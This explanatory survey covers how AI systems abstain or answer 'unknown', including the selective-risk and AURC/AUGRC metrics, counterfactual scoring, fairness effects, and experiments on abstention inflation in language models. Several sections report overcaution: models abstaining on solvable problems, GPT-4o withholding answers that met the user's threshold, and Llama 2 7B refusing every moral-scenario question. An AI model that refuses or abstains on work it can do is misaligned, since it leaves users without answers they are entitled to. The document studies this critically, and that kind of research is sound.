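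A model that responds to an accuracy target may still fall short of it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to accept a target for its accuracy on the questions it answers. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points below the highest target.

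GPT-4o was too cautious, withholding many answers that met the user's confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues instructed it to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, then compared its choices with the calibrated confidence they had recorded earlier. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of only 46%. According to the line they fitted to the data, at a threshold of 75% it would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 96%.

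### Selective risk and generalized risk

So far B has had one fixed abstention rate. A classifier with a confidence score can abstain at any rate, and researchers compare such classifiers across the whole range. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two error rates:

- selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answered items
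- generalized risk = wrong answers ÷ all items

B's selective risk is 6/60, or 10%, and its generalized risk is 6/100, or 6%. Both are 20% for A. Selective risk is the chance that an answer from B is wrong, which is useful to someone who has received one. Generalized risk is the chance that B will answer a new item and get it wrong. It is zero for a system that never answers, so it means little without the coverage. The average loss per item is the generalized risk plus c times the abstention rate (1 − coverage), or 0.06 + 0.4c for B.

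To draw a risk-coverage curve, an evaluator sorts the items from most to least confident, calculates the selective risk for the top 1, the top 2 and so on, and plots it against coverage. If the confidence score is useful, the curve starts low and rises towards the forced-choice error rate at full coverage. A language model that can answer "unknown" but gives no confidence score produces a single point, and B's is at 60% coverage and 10% risk.

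Kumaran and colleagues produced several such points for Gemma 3 27B without changing the prompt, by adding a pattern to the model's internal activations that raised or lowered its confidence. Coverage rose from 33.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 93% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Selective risk therefore rose by under 6 points, but generalized risk rose from about 14% to 43%. The extra answers were nearly as accurate as the others. Since the added pattern may also have changed some answers, the points don't necessarily lie on the curve of a single fixed classifier.

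### The area under the curve

To compare two curves, researchers usually reduce each to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the formula for N items as

AURC = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + ... + R_N),

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident answers. Lower is better.

A very confident error can distort the sum because it enters nearly every term and weighs most where k is small. If the most confident answer is wrong, R₁ is 100% regardless of the other answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of items with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1 over all items. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of 0.11, one at the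 median 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6, about 44 times the weight at the 10th.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk and call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. For right-or-wrong scoring, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

Here acc is the forced-choice accuracy, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones, and the second is the AUGRC that remains even with a perfect ranking. AUGRC is the share of all items that receive a wrong answer, averaged over every possible coverage. It is also half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn answers is wrong. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a confidence score that carries no information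 about correctness gives an AUGRC of half the forced-choice error rate.

The difference is visible with ten answers, two of them wrong, in three different orders of confidence:

| Ranks of the two errors (1 = most confident) | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.11 |

The top two orders separate right answers from wrong ones equally badly, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The order in the bottom row has a worse AUROC than the one in the top row but a much better AURC. AUGRC is consistent with AUROC in all three cases.

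Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, mostly because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset. AURC can therefore penalize a classifier most for items with doubtful labels. Across 13 confidence scores and six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the datasets.

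AUGRC may be too lenient for a user who accepts only the most confident 5% of answers, and who therefore has good reason to care about confident errors. It averages over every threshold, including many that a given user would never choose. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of diagnosis and term matching, one confidence score did better over the whole curve and the other did better by 8.2 points at the 10% setting, although neither difference was conclusive. The study also notes that two confidence scores from the same classifier have the same acc, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank them the same way.

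AUGRC can also score a bare "unknown" if the evaluator handles ties. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) does this by averaging over all orders of the tied items. For B, the 60 answered items tie at high confidence and the 40 abstained items tie at low confidence, which gives an AUGRC of 0.07. Random abstention would give 0.10, and 40 abstentions that caught every error would give 0.04. B is halfway between these two values, as it was on the share of errors. With a single label and a known forced-choice accuracy, AUGRC adds nothing to the share of errors, and computing either one requires the answers that B withheld.

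### Abstentions as missing answers

An evaluator who can change the prompt can usually get the withheld answers by asking a forced-choice follow-up. But someone testing a company's closed system may see only that B got 54 items right, got 6 wrong and left 40 blank. Its forced-choice accuracy could then be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Assuming that B would be as accurate on the blanks as on the items it answered gives 90%, which is ten points too high.

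Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data. They define the counterfactual score as a classifier's expected score if it could not abstain. This score matters when someone may later use the hidden answers. For example, a driver-assistance system may abstain and hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention, or a company may offer a free version that abstains and a paid version that doesn't.

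One of their examples shows how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the items it didn't answer. Out of 100 items, the classifier gets every item right in the easy half and 80% right in the hard half. It answers all 50 easy items but only 10 of the 50 hard ones, and gets 8 of those 10 right. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 97%. The 10 answered hard items suggest an accuracy of 80% on the 40 unanswered ones, which gives an estimated 50 + 8 + 32 = 90 right answers out of 100. If the classifier had abstained on the entire hard half, there would be no basis for estimating its accuracy there.

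The example relies on two conditions. First, among items that look the same to the classifier, those it answers and those it abstains on must have the same expected score. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds in their setting if the test items are independent of the training data, because the classifier then can't base its abstentions on the correct labels. Second, the classifier must have some chance of answering every kind of item. A fixed threshold breaks this condition because the classifier never answers items below it. For audits, they suggest that vendors agree to a minimum chance that the classifier will answer each item.

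With more complicated data, an evaluator has to model both the scores and the abstentions. For each item x, the paper's estimator calculates

μ(x) + [(1 − r)/(1 − π(x))] × (s − μ(x))

and averages the results. Here μ(x) is the predicted score for such an item, π(x) is the estimated probability of abstaining, r is 1 for an abstention and 0 for an answer, and s is the actual score. For an abstained item, only the prediction remains. For an answered item, the estimator also adds the prediction's error, and it gives more weight to items of a kind that the classifier rarely answers, since they stand in for many hidden ones.

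In simulations with 2,000 items, this method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should, when flexible models supplied μ and π. With simple linear models, they missed it every time. Intervals based on the predictions alone, without the correction, missed it in at least 64% of runs. In a test on CIFAR-100, two systems used the same classifier with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, and the method correctly found no difference between their hidden abilities. But fixed thresholds break the second condition, and Choe and colleagues say the method still worked because the two systems abstained on similar items with similar hidden scores.

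A language model that always picks its most probable token gives the same response to the same prompt every time, so it never answers an item on which it abstains. If the model samples its tokens instead, it may answer an item in some runs and abstain in others. But its reasoning may have gone better in the runs where it answered, in which case those answers would overstate how accurate it would have been in the runs where it abstained.

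Asking a follow-up question when a model abstains measures its accuracy on those problems directly, but also changes the prompt. Ling and colleagues' follow-up gave an accuracy of about 66% on the abstained problems. Subtracting the models' right answers with the third label from their right answers under forced choice gives about 58%. The gap may come from averaging over models, or from the models answering differently in the two settings. Subtraction raises the break-even penalty for abstaining from 0.34 to 0.42, so an evaluator should say which method produced the figure.

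Good hidden answers can count for or against a system, depending on what it is for. Condessa and colleagues propose classification quality, the share of items that the system either answers correctly or withholds when it would have been wrong. Choe and colleagues compare their classifier with a second one that gets only 60% right in the hard half. The first classifier has the better counterfactual score, 0.90 against 0.80, but the worse classification quality, 0.66 against 0.72, because more of its abstentions were unnecessary. A buyer who plans to use the hidden answers should prefer the first classifier. Classification quality better shows whether a system abstains on the right items, but a system can score higher on it because its hidden answers are worse.

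### How dropping items distorts a count

People also use classifiers to estimate proportions, such as the share of messages that are complaints. Errors in such an estimate can cancel out, but abstentions often don't. Suppose 30 of 100 messages are complaints. A classifier abstains on 15 of the complaints, because many are indirect, and on 10 of the 70 other messages. It labels the remaining 75 correctly. If an analyst drops the abstentions, the estimated share is 15/75, or 20%, although the true share is 30% and selective accuracy is 100%.

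In general, if the true share is s and the classifier abstains on a share a₁ of the complaints and a₀ of the other messages, the estimate with perfect labels is

s(1 − a₁) / [s(1 − a₁) + (1 − s)(1 − a₀)].

This equals s only when a₁ and a₀ are equal. Otherwise it understates the share of whichever class the classifier abstains on more often. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that abstention concentrated on one class biases decisions. Without further information, the analyst can only say that the share of complaints lies between 15% (none of the 25 abstentions are complaints) and 40% (all of them are). A person can narrow that range with little effort by reading a random sample of the 25.

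The problem is different when the third label is a neutral class. If 20 of 100 reviews are positive, 10 are negative and 70 are neutral, then 67% of the reviews with an opinion are positive, but only 20% of all reviews are. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to present 67% as the share of all customers who are pleased, or to mix neutral reviews with ones the classifier couldn't label.

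### Accuracy gaps between groups

Averages can also hide which people benefit from abstention. Suppose the 100 items concern 80 people from a majority group and 20 from a minority group, and the totals for A and B stay the same.

| | A: right / wrong | A: accuracy | B: right / wrong | B: abstained | B: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 / 10 | 88% | 50 / 1 | 29 | 98% |
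| Minority | 10 / 10 | 50% | 4 / 5 | 11 | 44% |

B's selective accuracy is still 90% overall, but the gap between the groups has grown from about 38 points to 54, and the minority's answers are less accurate than under forced choice.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually goes with one label. For example, X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and clue, then raised the confidence threshold.

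Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the classifier abstained more. The group that started with the lowest accuracy improved steadily only on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its accuracy fell on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and both rose and fell on the other three. Even on MultiNLI, the worst group gained less than the next-worst. When the classifier answered half of the items, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

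To test whether the abstentions were uneven across groups, the researchers built a reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. In the invented example, this reference would keep 67.5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones in each group, giving the minority a selective accuracy of 69% instead of 44%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on their worst groups.

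Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the items with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, 69% of its answers are right, and removing the items with margins between −1 and 1 raises accuracy to 82%. If the mean is −0.5, the same step lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including the normal curve, abstention raises the accuracy of a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below.

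This suggests fixing the classifier before adding the third label. In models trained to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, abstention raised that group's accuracy on all five datasets. That training requires a group label for each training item, and developers often don't have these labels.

Later work mostly supports the warning but shows that the effect varies. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that abstention can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about small subgroups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, measured statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives a given label. Abstention unpredictably improved or worsened parity, much as random abstention did. On the benchmark's income dataset, methods that never abstained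 did best on five of six fairness measures.

Abstention can still help a designer meet a fairness requirement such as equalised odds, which requires each group to have the same rates of false positives and false negatives. According to a 2021 result that *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites, a classifier that must decide on every item cannot always meet that requirement. A classifier that can abstain may equalise the error rates by leaving more of one group's cases undecided. In the example above, B left 55% of the minority's cases undecided and 36% of the majority's, and that difference would remain even if its answers were equally accurate for both groups.

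## Experiments that add "unknown" to questions with a right answer

If every question has a right answer, an evaluator can estimate whether abstentions replaced right or wrong answers. Ling and colleagues ran ten experiments on such questions and concluded that models often abstain because the prompt offers a third label, even on problems they can solve. They call this "abstention inflation". Their data show that the label displaces many right answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models were sure of those answers. The prompts also let models make a different mistake, claiming that a solvable problem has no solution.

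### Logic problems and four-option questions

The logic problems came from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. FLD contains artificial problems built from nonsense facts, with proofs of 1 to 20 steps, and FOLIO contains problems in ordinary language with shorter proofs. Ling and colleagues took 250 true and 250 false hypotheses from each and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on them, with and without a third permitted answer. They also added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, logic and general academic subjects.

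On the logic problems, the models abstained 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the four-option questions, they abstained about 2% of the time and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

The researchers used a partner company's service, which runs the models on its own machines. They say the models perform very differently there than the public versions do, and they are still looking into why. Comparisons between prompts are therefore safer than claims about the public models, provided that the company's versions stayed the same throughout.

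The table gives the logic results as percentages. Wrong answers make up the rest after right answers and abstentions.

| Model and collection | Forced choice: right / wrong | With third label: right / wrong / abstained | Selective accuracy | Net share of abstentions that replaced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, FLD | 78.4 / 21.6 | 53.0 / 4.6 / 42.4 | 92 | 40 |
| GPT, FLD | 61.9 / 38.1 | 23.2 / 7.4 / 69.4 | 76 | 44 |
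| Gemini, FLD | 76.5 / 23.5 | 54.1 / 7.3 / 38.6 | 88 | 42 |
| DeepSeek, FOLIO | 87.0 / 13.0 | 75.4 / 5.2 / 19.4 | 94 | 40 |
| GPT, FOLIO | 84.2 / 15.8 | 72.0 / 5.8 / 22.2 | 93 | 45 |
| Gemini, FOLIO | 88.0 / 12.0 | 79.2 / 5.4 / 15.4 | 94 | 43 |

With the third label, DeepSeek's right answers on FLD fell by 25.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by 17.0, so its selective accuracy rose from 78% to 92%. Selective accuracy also rose in the other five rows. Across all six rows, the share of problems answered wrongly ranged from 12% to 38% under forced choice and from 4.6% to 7.4% with the third label.

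If the models had abstained at random, the last column would equal the forced-choice error rate. On FOLIO it is about three times as high, so the models abstained much more often on problems they tended to get wrong. For GPT on FLD, it is 44% and the forced-choice error rate is 38%, so GPT's abstentions were only slightly better than random.

Ling and colleagues find that accuracy on the logic problems falls almost exactly linearly, by 5.6 points for every 10 points of abstention, and they offer this as a forecast of how much accuracy is lost by adding the third label. The other 4.4 points of abstention replace wrong answers. By the break-even test, the label is worth having in every row if an abstention is less than about 0.4 times as bad as an error.

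These totals show net changes, and a model may also change its answer without abstaining. DeepSeek answered 392 of the 500 FLD problems correctly under forced choice and abstained on 212 when given the third label. It had answered only 108 incorrectly, so at least 104 of the abstentions were on problems it had answered correctly. All 212 could have been, if DeepSeek also corrected many of its earlier errors. The net figure of 127 is a reasonable estimate if its other answers stayed the same, but confirming it would require comparing the answers problem by problem.

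### What the prompts asked

To test whether the word "Unknown" mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", and found no significant difference. They then tried "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose "Triangular" for more than 30% of the FLD problems and for 14% to 21% of the FOLIO problems. They chose "Cerulean" slightly less often than "Unknown" in three of the six combinations of model and collection, and two of those differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

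These results are not enough to show that any extra option causes abstention, because adding the third label also changed the question in the FLD prompt. The question went from whether the hypothesis is "logically true or false given the facts" to whether it is "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts". The random-word prompts change only the label, so their question still includes "undetermined".

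A model that is told about three possibilities and sees the labels "True", "False" and "Triangular" can work out by elimination that "Triangular" means "undetermined". So the experiment shows that models can infer what a strange label stands for, but not that they would choose a meaningless one. To test that, researchers could ask only whether the hypothesis is true or false, then list "Triangular" as a third answer.

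The same wording affects two other comparisons. When Ling and colleagues relabelled the three answers A, B and C, the abstention rate changed by at most 6.3 points, but the instruction still contained the word "undetermined". The prompts for four-option questions never used that word. They instructed the model to select one of the given options and listed "Unknown" last. The low abstention rate on those questions could come from the different instruction, the different kind of question or the larger number of substantive options.

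Wording seems to matter more when the option itself has to convey its meaning. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, removed the correct answer from questions and offered different ways to avoid the remaining options. Models abstained most when they could reject all the answers, less when they could admit uncertainty, and least when they could ask for help. In one comparison, the rate was 25% for admitting uncertainty and 20% for asking for help. Rejecting every answer is a claim about the question, while "I don't know" describes the model, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for both.

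*CLEAR* also tested adding "I don't know" to an existing set of answers. Only 4 of 17 models responded as the researchers expected, by choosing "I don't know" while giving fewer wrong answers or using the other form of abstention less. Some of the other models gave wrong answers more often than before.

### "Undetermined" as a wrong answer

Allowing only "true" and "false" as answers to a logic problem gives the model a useful hint that the facts settle the matter. A model that finds no proof of the hypothesis or of its opposite can infer that it has missed something, and either keep looking or guess. If "undetermined" is also allowed, failing to find a proof seems like a reason to choose it. The third label therefore makes the problem harder, because the model also has to establish that a proof exists.

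An FLD problem shows how this can happen. GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether a person called Kendra is presidential. Under forced choice, it found a five-step proof, which used several facts to establish that a "greenbottle" has a certain property. With the third label, it wrote that no fact on the list stated this property directly and answered "Unknown", without continuing to search for a proof that was still available.

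According to the premises of a FOLIO problem, Jack is either a human or a phone. They also imply that he is human. The hypothesis is that he is a thing and an iPhone. The dataset's answer is "false", which follows if "either a human or a phone" rules out being both. The model reasoned that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say its reasoning had already refuted the hypothesis by describing a case in which Jack is not a phone. But one such case shows only that the hypothesis doesn't have to be true. If "or" allows Jack to be both, "Uncertain" is correct.

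This kind of mistake would also explain the reasons the models later selected for abstaining. They could select either that the information was insufficient or that the problem was too difficult and they had given up. They nearly always selected insufficient information, which was how the prompt had defined the third label. This reason was false, but it was consistent with their first answer.

The models could use "Unknown" as a class. They answered "Unknown" on 85.1% of problems whose premises don't settle the answer and on 34.5% of solvable ones. With "undetermined" as the signal, these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3. The models separated the two kinds of problem fairly well but leaned towards calling a problem undetermined.

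In a set that mixed both kinds of problem, the label would sometimes be the right answer. At these rates, offering it would raise overall accuracy if more than about 19% of the problems were undetermined.

The 34.5% and 85.1% figures come from different problems, which may differ in other ways. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Arctic science, avoids this by including each question in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a plausible wrong answer in its place. Both versions offer "I abstain from answering", so a difference in how often the model picks it must come from the other options. Abstaining when the correct answer is present counts as "false abstention".

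*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removes necessary information from medical exam questions and, separately, adds an option to abstain. In its illustrated example, adding the option made the model less certain on the complete question, and the model favoured abstaining on the incomplete one.

*MuSeToM* (2026) found a similar effect outside formal logic. It tests whether models can follow changes in a character's beliefs by asking whether an event changed what the character believed. The researchers added an option saying there was not enough information to tell. With the original question wording, wrong "changed" answers on the most misleading items fell from 41.7% to 35.0%, while "changed" answers on items with cues that pointed to a change fell from 76.7% to 59.2%. The option therefore removed more of the answers that the cues supported than of the mistaken ones, and the gap between the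 two kinds of item shrank from 35 points to 24.

### Asking again without the third label

For the forced-choice follow-up, Ling and colleagues kept the first exchange in the conversation and added a message. In it, they told the model to pay more attention, said that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", and required it to answer true or false.

The models got 66.1% of these problems right, with a range of 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and collection. Ling and colleagues argue that a model unable to answer would score no more than 50%, and that the abstentions therefore reflect a bias rather than an inability.

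But a model that is 66% sure can be right to abstain if a wrong answer is sufficiently worse than an abstention. The prompt didn't specify how much worse it was, so the follow-up can't show that abstaining was a mistake.

The follow-up also gave the models new information. If a model had chosen "Unknown" because it judged the facts insufficient, the message corrected that judgment. The models could also build on their earlier reasoning in a second attempt at the problem. This help could explain part of the gap between 66.1% and the roughly 58% obtained by subtracting the first-round scores.

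Ling and colleagues use the follow-up to estimate how many of the abstained problems the models could really solve. If a model knows the answers to a share α and tosses a coin on the rest, its accuracy is P = α + ½(1 − α), which gives

α = 2P − 1.

With P at 66.1%, α is about 32%. They call this a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect the limits of the model's knowledge, but that holds only if every problem is either fully known or a blind guess. A model that was 66% sure about each problem would produce the same total without knowing any answer for certain.

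Applying the formula to the first round makes the abstentions look more reasonable. GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of the FLD problems right under forced choice, which implies that it knew about 24% of the answers and guessed the other 76%. If it had abstained on every guess, it would have got 24% right and none wrong. With the third label, it got 23% right and 7% wrong, and abstained on 69%.

Ling and colleagues describe this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had answered correctly. But by their own formula, the model behaved much like one that abstains exactly when it would otherwise guess. This interpretation is supported by the follow-up, in which GPT got 52.5% right on the problems it had abstained on, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

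These problems make up about a third of all abstentions. If the 66.1% is an average over problems, the models got about 73% right on the remaining two-thirds. Abstaining looks harder to justify there, since it would be better than answering on average only if an abstention were less than about 27% as bad as an error.

The formula implies that DeepSeek guessed on 43% of the FLD problems, and DeepSeek abstained on 42%. In the table's other four rows, the models abstained less often than the formula implies they had guessed. This comparison covers only the number of abstentions, and it counts every forced-choice error as an unlucky guess, although some may have been confident mistakes.

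A more cautious calculation counts the errors that remained with the third label as confident mistakes and the errors it removed as wrong guesses. Guesses between two options should be right about as often as wrong, so the 17.0 points of errors removed for DeepSeek on FLD imply 34.0 points of guesses among its 42.4 points of abstentions. The remaining 8.4 points, or 20% of the abstentions, would be questions whose answers the model knew. The same calculation gives 10% to 20% in the other rows. It again assumes that the models' other answers stayed the same, but it suggests that 32% may overstate the problem.

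### Did the models have the answer before abstaining?

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models often reached the right answer while reasoning and replaced it with "Unknown" at the end. To test this, they had a separate language model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, read the reasoning and decide whether it supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the problems, accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the third label was available, but the share of cases in which the separate model failed to recover the correct label from the reasoning rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

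But the probe was not very accurate. Under forced choice, it recovered the correct label from about 66% of the reasoning, although 79.4% of the final answers were correct. On the problems where the models abstained, its failure rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%, so the third label affected the reasoning there more than the overall figure suggests. The probe found the correct label in 40.6% of those cases and the opposite label in 37.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the probe alone can't establish that the models still had the answer.

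The probe was also unlikely to recognise when a model had found no proof. Long reasoning exceeded the probe's input limit, so the researchers split it into overlapping passages and used the one with the strongest evidence for or against the hypothesis. If a model found partial support, failed to complete the proof and concluded that the answer was undetermined, the probe could still classify its reasoning as support for "true". The low share of neutral verdicts on abstained problems (22.1%) is therefore poor evidence that the final "Unknown" contradicted the reasoning.

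In a second test, Ling and colleagues compared prompts with and without "UNKNOWN" as a permitted answer in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with versions available from different stages of training. The model processes text through a series of layers, and the logit lens applies its final output step to an earlier layer to show which words would be most probable if processing stopped there. Over the last 8 of 33 layers, permitting "UNKNOWN" raised the word's log-probability by an average of 13.9 in the version trained on example conversations, 4.7 in the base version and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning instead.

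Only the prompt with the third label mentions "UNKNOWN" and explains when to choose it, so the word should become more likely in any model that follows the instruction, whether or not choosing it is a mistake. Its emergence late in the model's layers also doesn't show that it replaced an earlier answer. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, applied the same method to models choosing between two ordinary labels. In two of the three models they examined, the preference for one label over the other also emerged only in the final layers.

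Ling and colleagues note that they did not read "true" or "false" directly from the middle layers. They inferred from the late rise of "UNKNOWN" and the follow-up that the answer was still there. Probing those layers directly for the correct label would be a better test.

### Stability, training and size

When Ling and colleagues asked three more times about the problems on which the models had abstained, the models chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them. If each response were an independent draw at the model's average abstention rate, this would happen for 8.2%. The result rules out random noise but not uncertainty, because a problem that is hard for a model once will usually be hard for it again. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes the model's choice of words more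 random, changed it by at most 7.4 points.

Models abstained more often on problems with longer proofs (rank correlation 0.32). Either uncertainty or an incomplete search for a proof would produce this pattern. But the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems that needed only one to three steps. This is some of the better evidence for abstention inflation, since these models should usually be able to find proofs that short.

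Training appears to influence how readily a model uses the "unknown" label. Ling and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 models, each in a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version also trained to follow requests. In the two smaller sizes, the tuned versions were more accurate and abstained more. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two larger sizes, the accuracy gain remained, but the difference in abstention mostly disappeared.

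As the models got larger, the tuned versions abstained less and the base versions abstained more, so their rates converged. Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards "Unknown" both when a problem has no answer and when the model can't find one. Small models may then learn to use the label too broadly. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments don't test it, since nobody varied the examples of abstention in the training data.

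### A third label that nobody offered

Chat training can also lead a model to answer with a third label that it wasn't offered. Guo and Yuan studied diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They showed the models a few sentences, each followed by one of two labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for lines from film reviews, then asked them to label a new sentence. Neither the instructions nor the examples included a neutral option.

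The chat-trained model LLaDA-8B-Instruct sometimes answered "neutral" anyway. With three to eight examples, between 9% and 19% of its answers in each test condition fell outside the two labels, and 91% to 97% of those were "neutral". By 24 examples, none of its answers fell outside the two labels. The base version never gave such an answer.

With no examples, the chat-trained model's stray answers included numbers, "yes", "no" and star ratings, but not "neutral". It apparently needed a few examples to recognise the kind of task, and more to learn that only two labels were allowed. These rates don't show whether the model used "neutral" for mild or mixed sentences. They are still a reason to check the answers to a forced choice, because an evaluator who discards answers outside the pair as formatting errors would miss a third label that the model uses consistently.

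### When models hardly use the option

Models lost little accuracy on Ling and colleagues' four-option questions when they could answer "unknown", but GPT-5.4-nano used that option far too rarely to prevent most of its mistakes on LogiQA, the hardest of the four sets. It abstained on only 5.6% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 49.4% under forced choice to 44.2%. Its right answers fell by only 0.4 points, so nearly all the abstentions replaced errors on balance, which means the option was informative when the model used it.

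Kumaran and colleagues also used four-option questions when they found that confidence predicts abstention. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effects of the other possible influences they tested, including features of each question's meaning and the availability of relevant outside knowledge. A model's rating of its own certainty, given in a separate prompt before it could abstain, also helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed.

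However, these results come from models that use the option. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, found that adding the option can be useful even when models don't choose it. They tested four small models on four sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with the original four options and once with "I don't know" added at a random position. The system kept the answer if it was the same both times and abstained if it changed in any way.

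Their published counts add up as follows for the 1,600 pairs of answers:

| First answer | Changed to "I don't know" | Changed to another option | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 11 | 138 | 807 |
| Wrong (644) | 21 | 301 | 322 |

The models chose "I don't know" for 2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it once in 400 questions, although it had answered 155 of them wrongly. The models switched between the ordinary options about 14 times as often, and 69% of those switches were away from a wrong answer. The method counts both kinds of change as abstentions, so it abstained on 29% of the questions. Of these abstentions, 68% replaced errors, compared with 40% for random abstention. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 60% to 71% when all questions were pooled (68% if each combination of model and question set counts equally).

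The main measure in *Second Guess* is composite risk, which adds the wrong answers to the right answers that the system withheld. It fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. The best competing method asked the model to check its own answer and abstained if the model rejected it. Its reported composite risk was 32.6%, but this equals its error rate, which would mean it withheld no right answers.

Its other results contradict that. Llama had answered 80 of the 100 commonsense questions correctly. With self-checking, it got 58 right and 9 wrong and abstained on 33, so it must have abstained on at least 13 questions it had first answered correctly. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of *Second Guess* in that case.

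It is less clear whether the "I don't know" option contributed to the result. Adding an option changes the letters of the options below it, and small models can be sensitive to such changes. Asking the models a second time with an irrelevant fifth option, or with the same four options in a new order, would show whether their answers are just as unstable without any mention of uncertainty. The models also answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The gains were largest where the models had been least accurate, and Qwen3 4B, which answered 86% of the commonsense questions correctly, showed no improvement in composite risk.

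Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Look at the Text*, that extra options make answers unstable. They added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to MMLU questions. They recorded each model's answer both as the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the response and as the answer given in the full response.

For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, adding the extra options changed the most probable letter on up to 70% of the questions, but changed the written answers much less. Even without the extra options, the most probable letter often disagreed with the written answer, in 57% of cases for Gemma 7B. Mistral 7B usually began its response with its chosen letter, and its most probable letter and written answer each changed on about 25% of the questions.

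The measure also affected how often the models seemed to abstain. For Llama 2 13B, the most probable letter was that of one of the three extra options in up to 14.2% of responses. These were spread fairly evenly among the three, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was choosing them by chance. Mistral was the only model whose written answers expressed uncertainty. Llama 2 7B refused, for safety reasons, to answer any of the 895 questions about moral scenarios, even though the most probable letter gave an apparent answer to each one.

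## Experiments that add a neutral option where neither answer is correct

Many questions have no answer key, unlike Ling and colleagues' logic problems. An auditor may ask which of two equally qualified people should get a job, or which of two latecomers was the secretary when the story doesn't say. In both cases, the evidence supports only the neutral option. Other researchers ask whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, a question on which a reasonable person could pick either side or neither.

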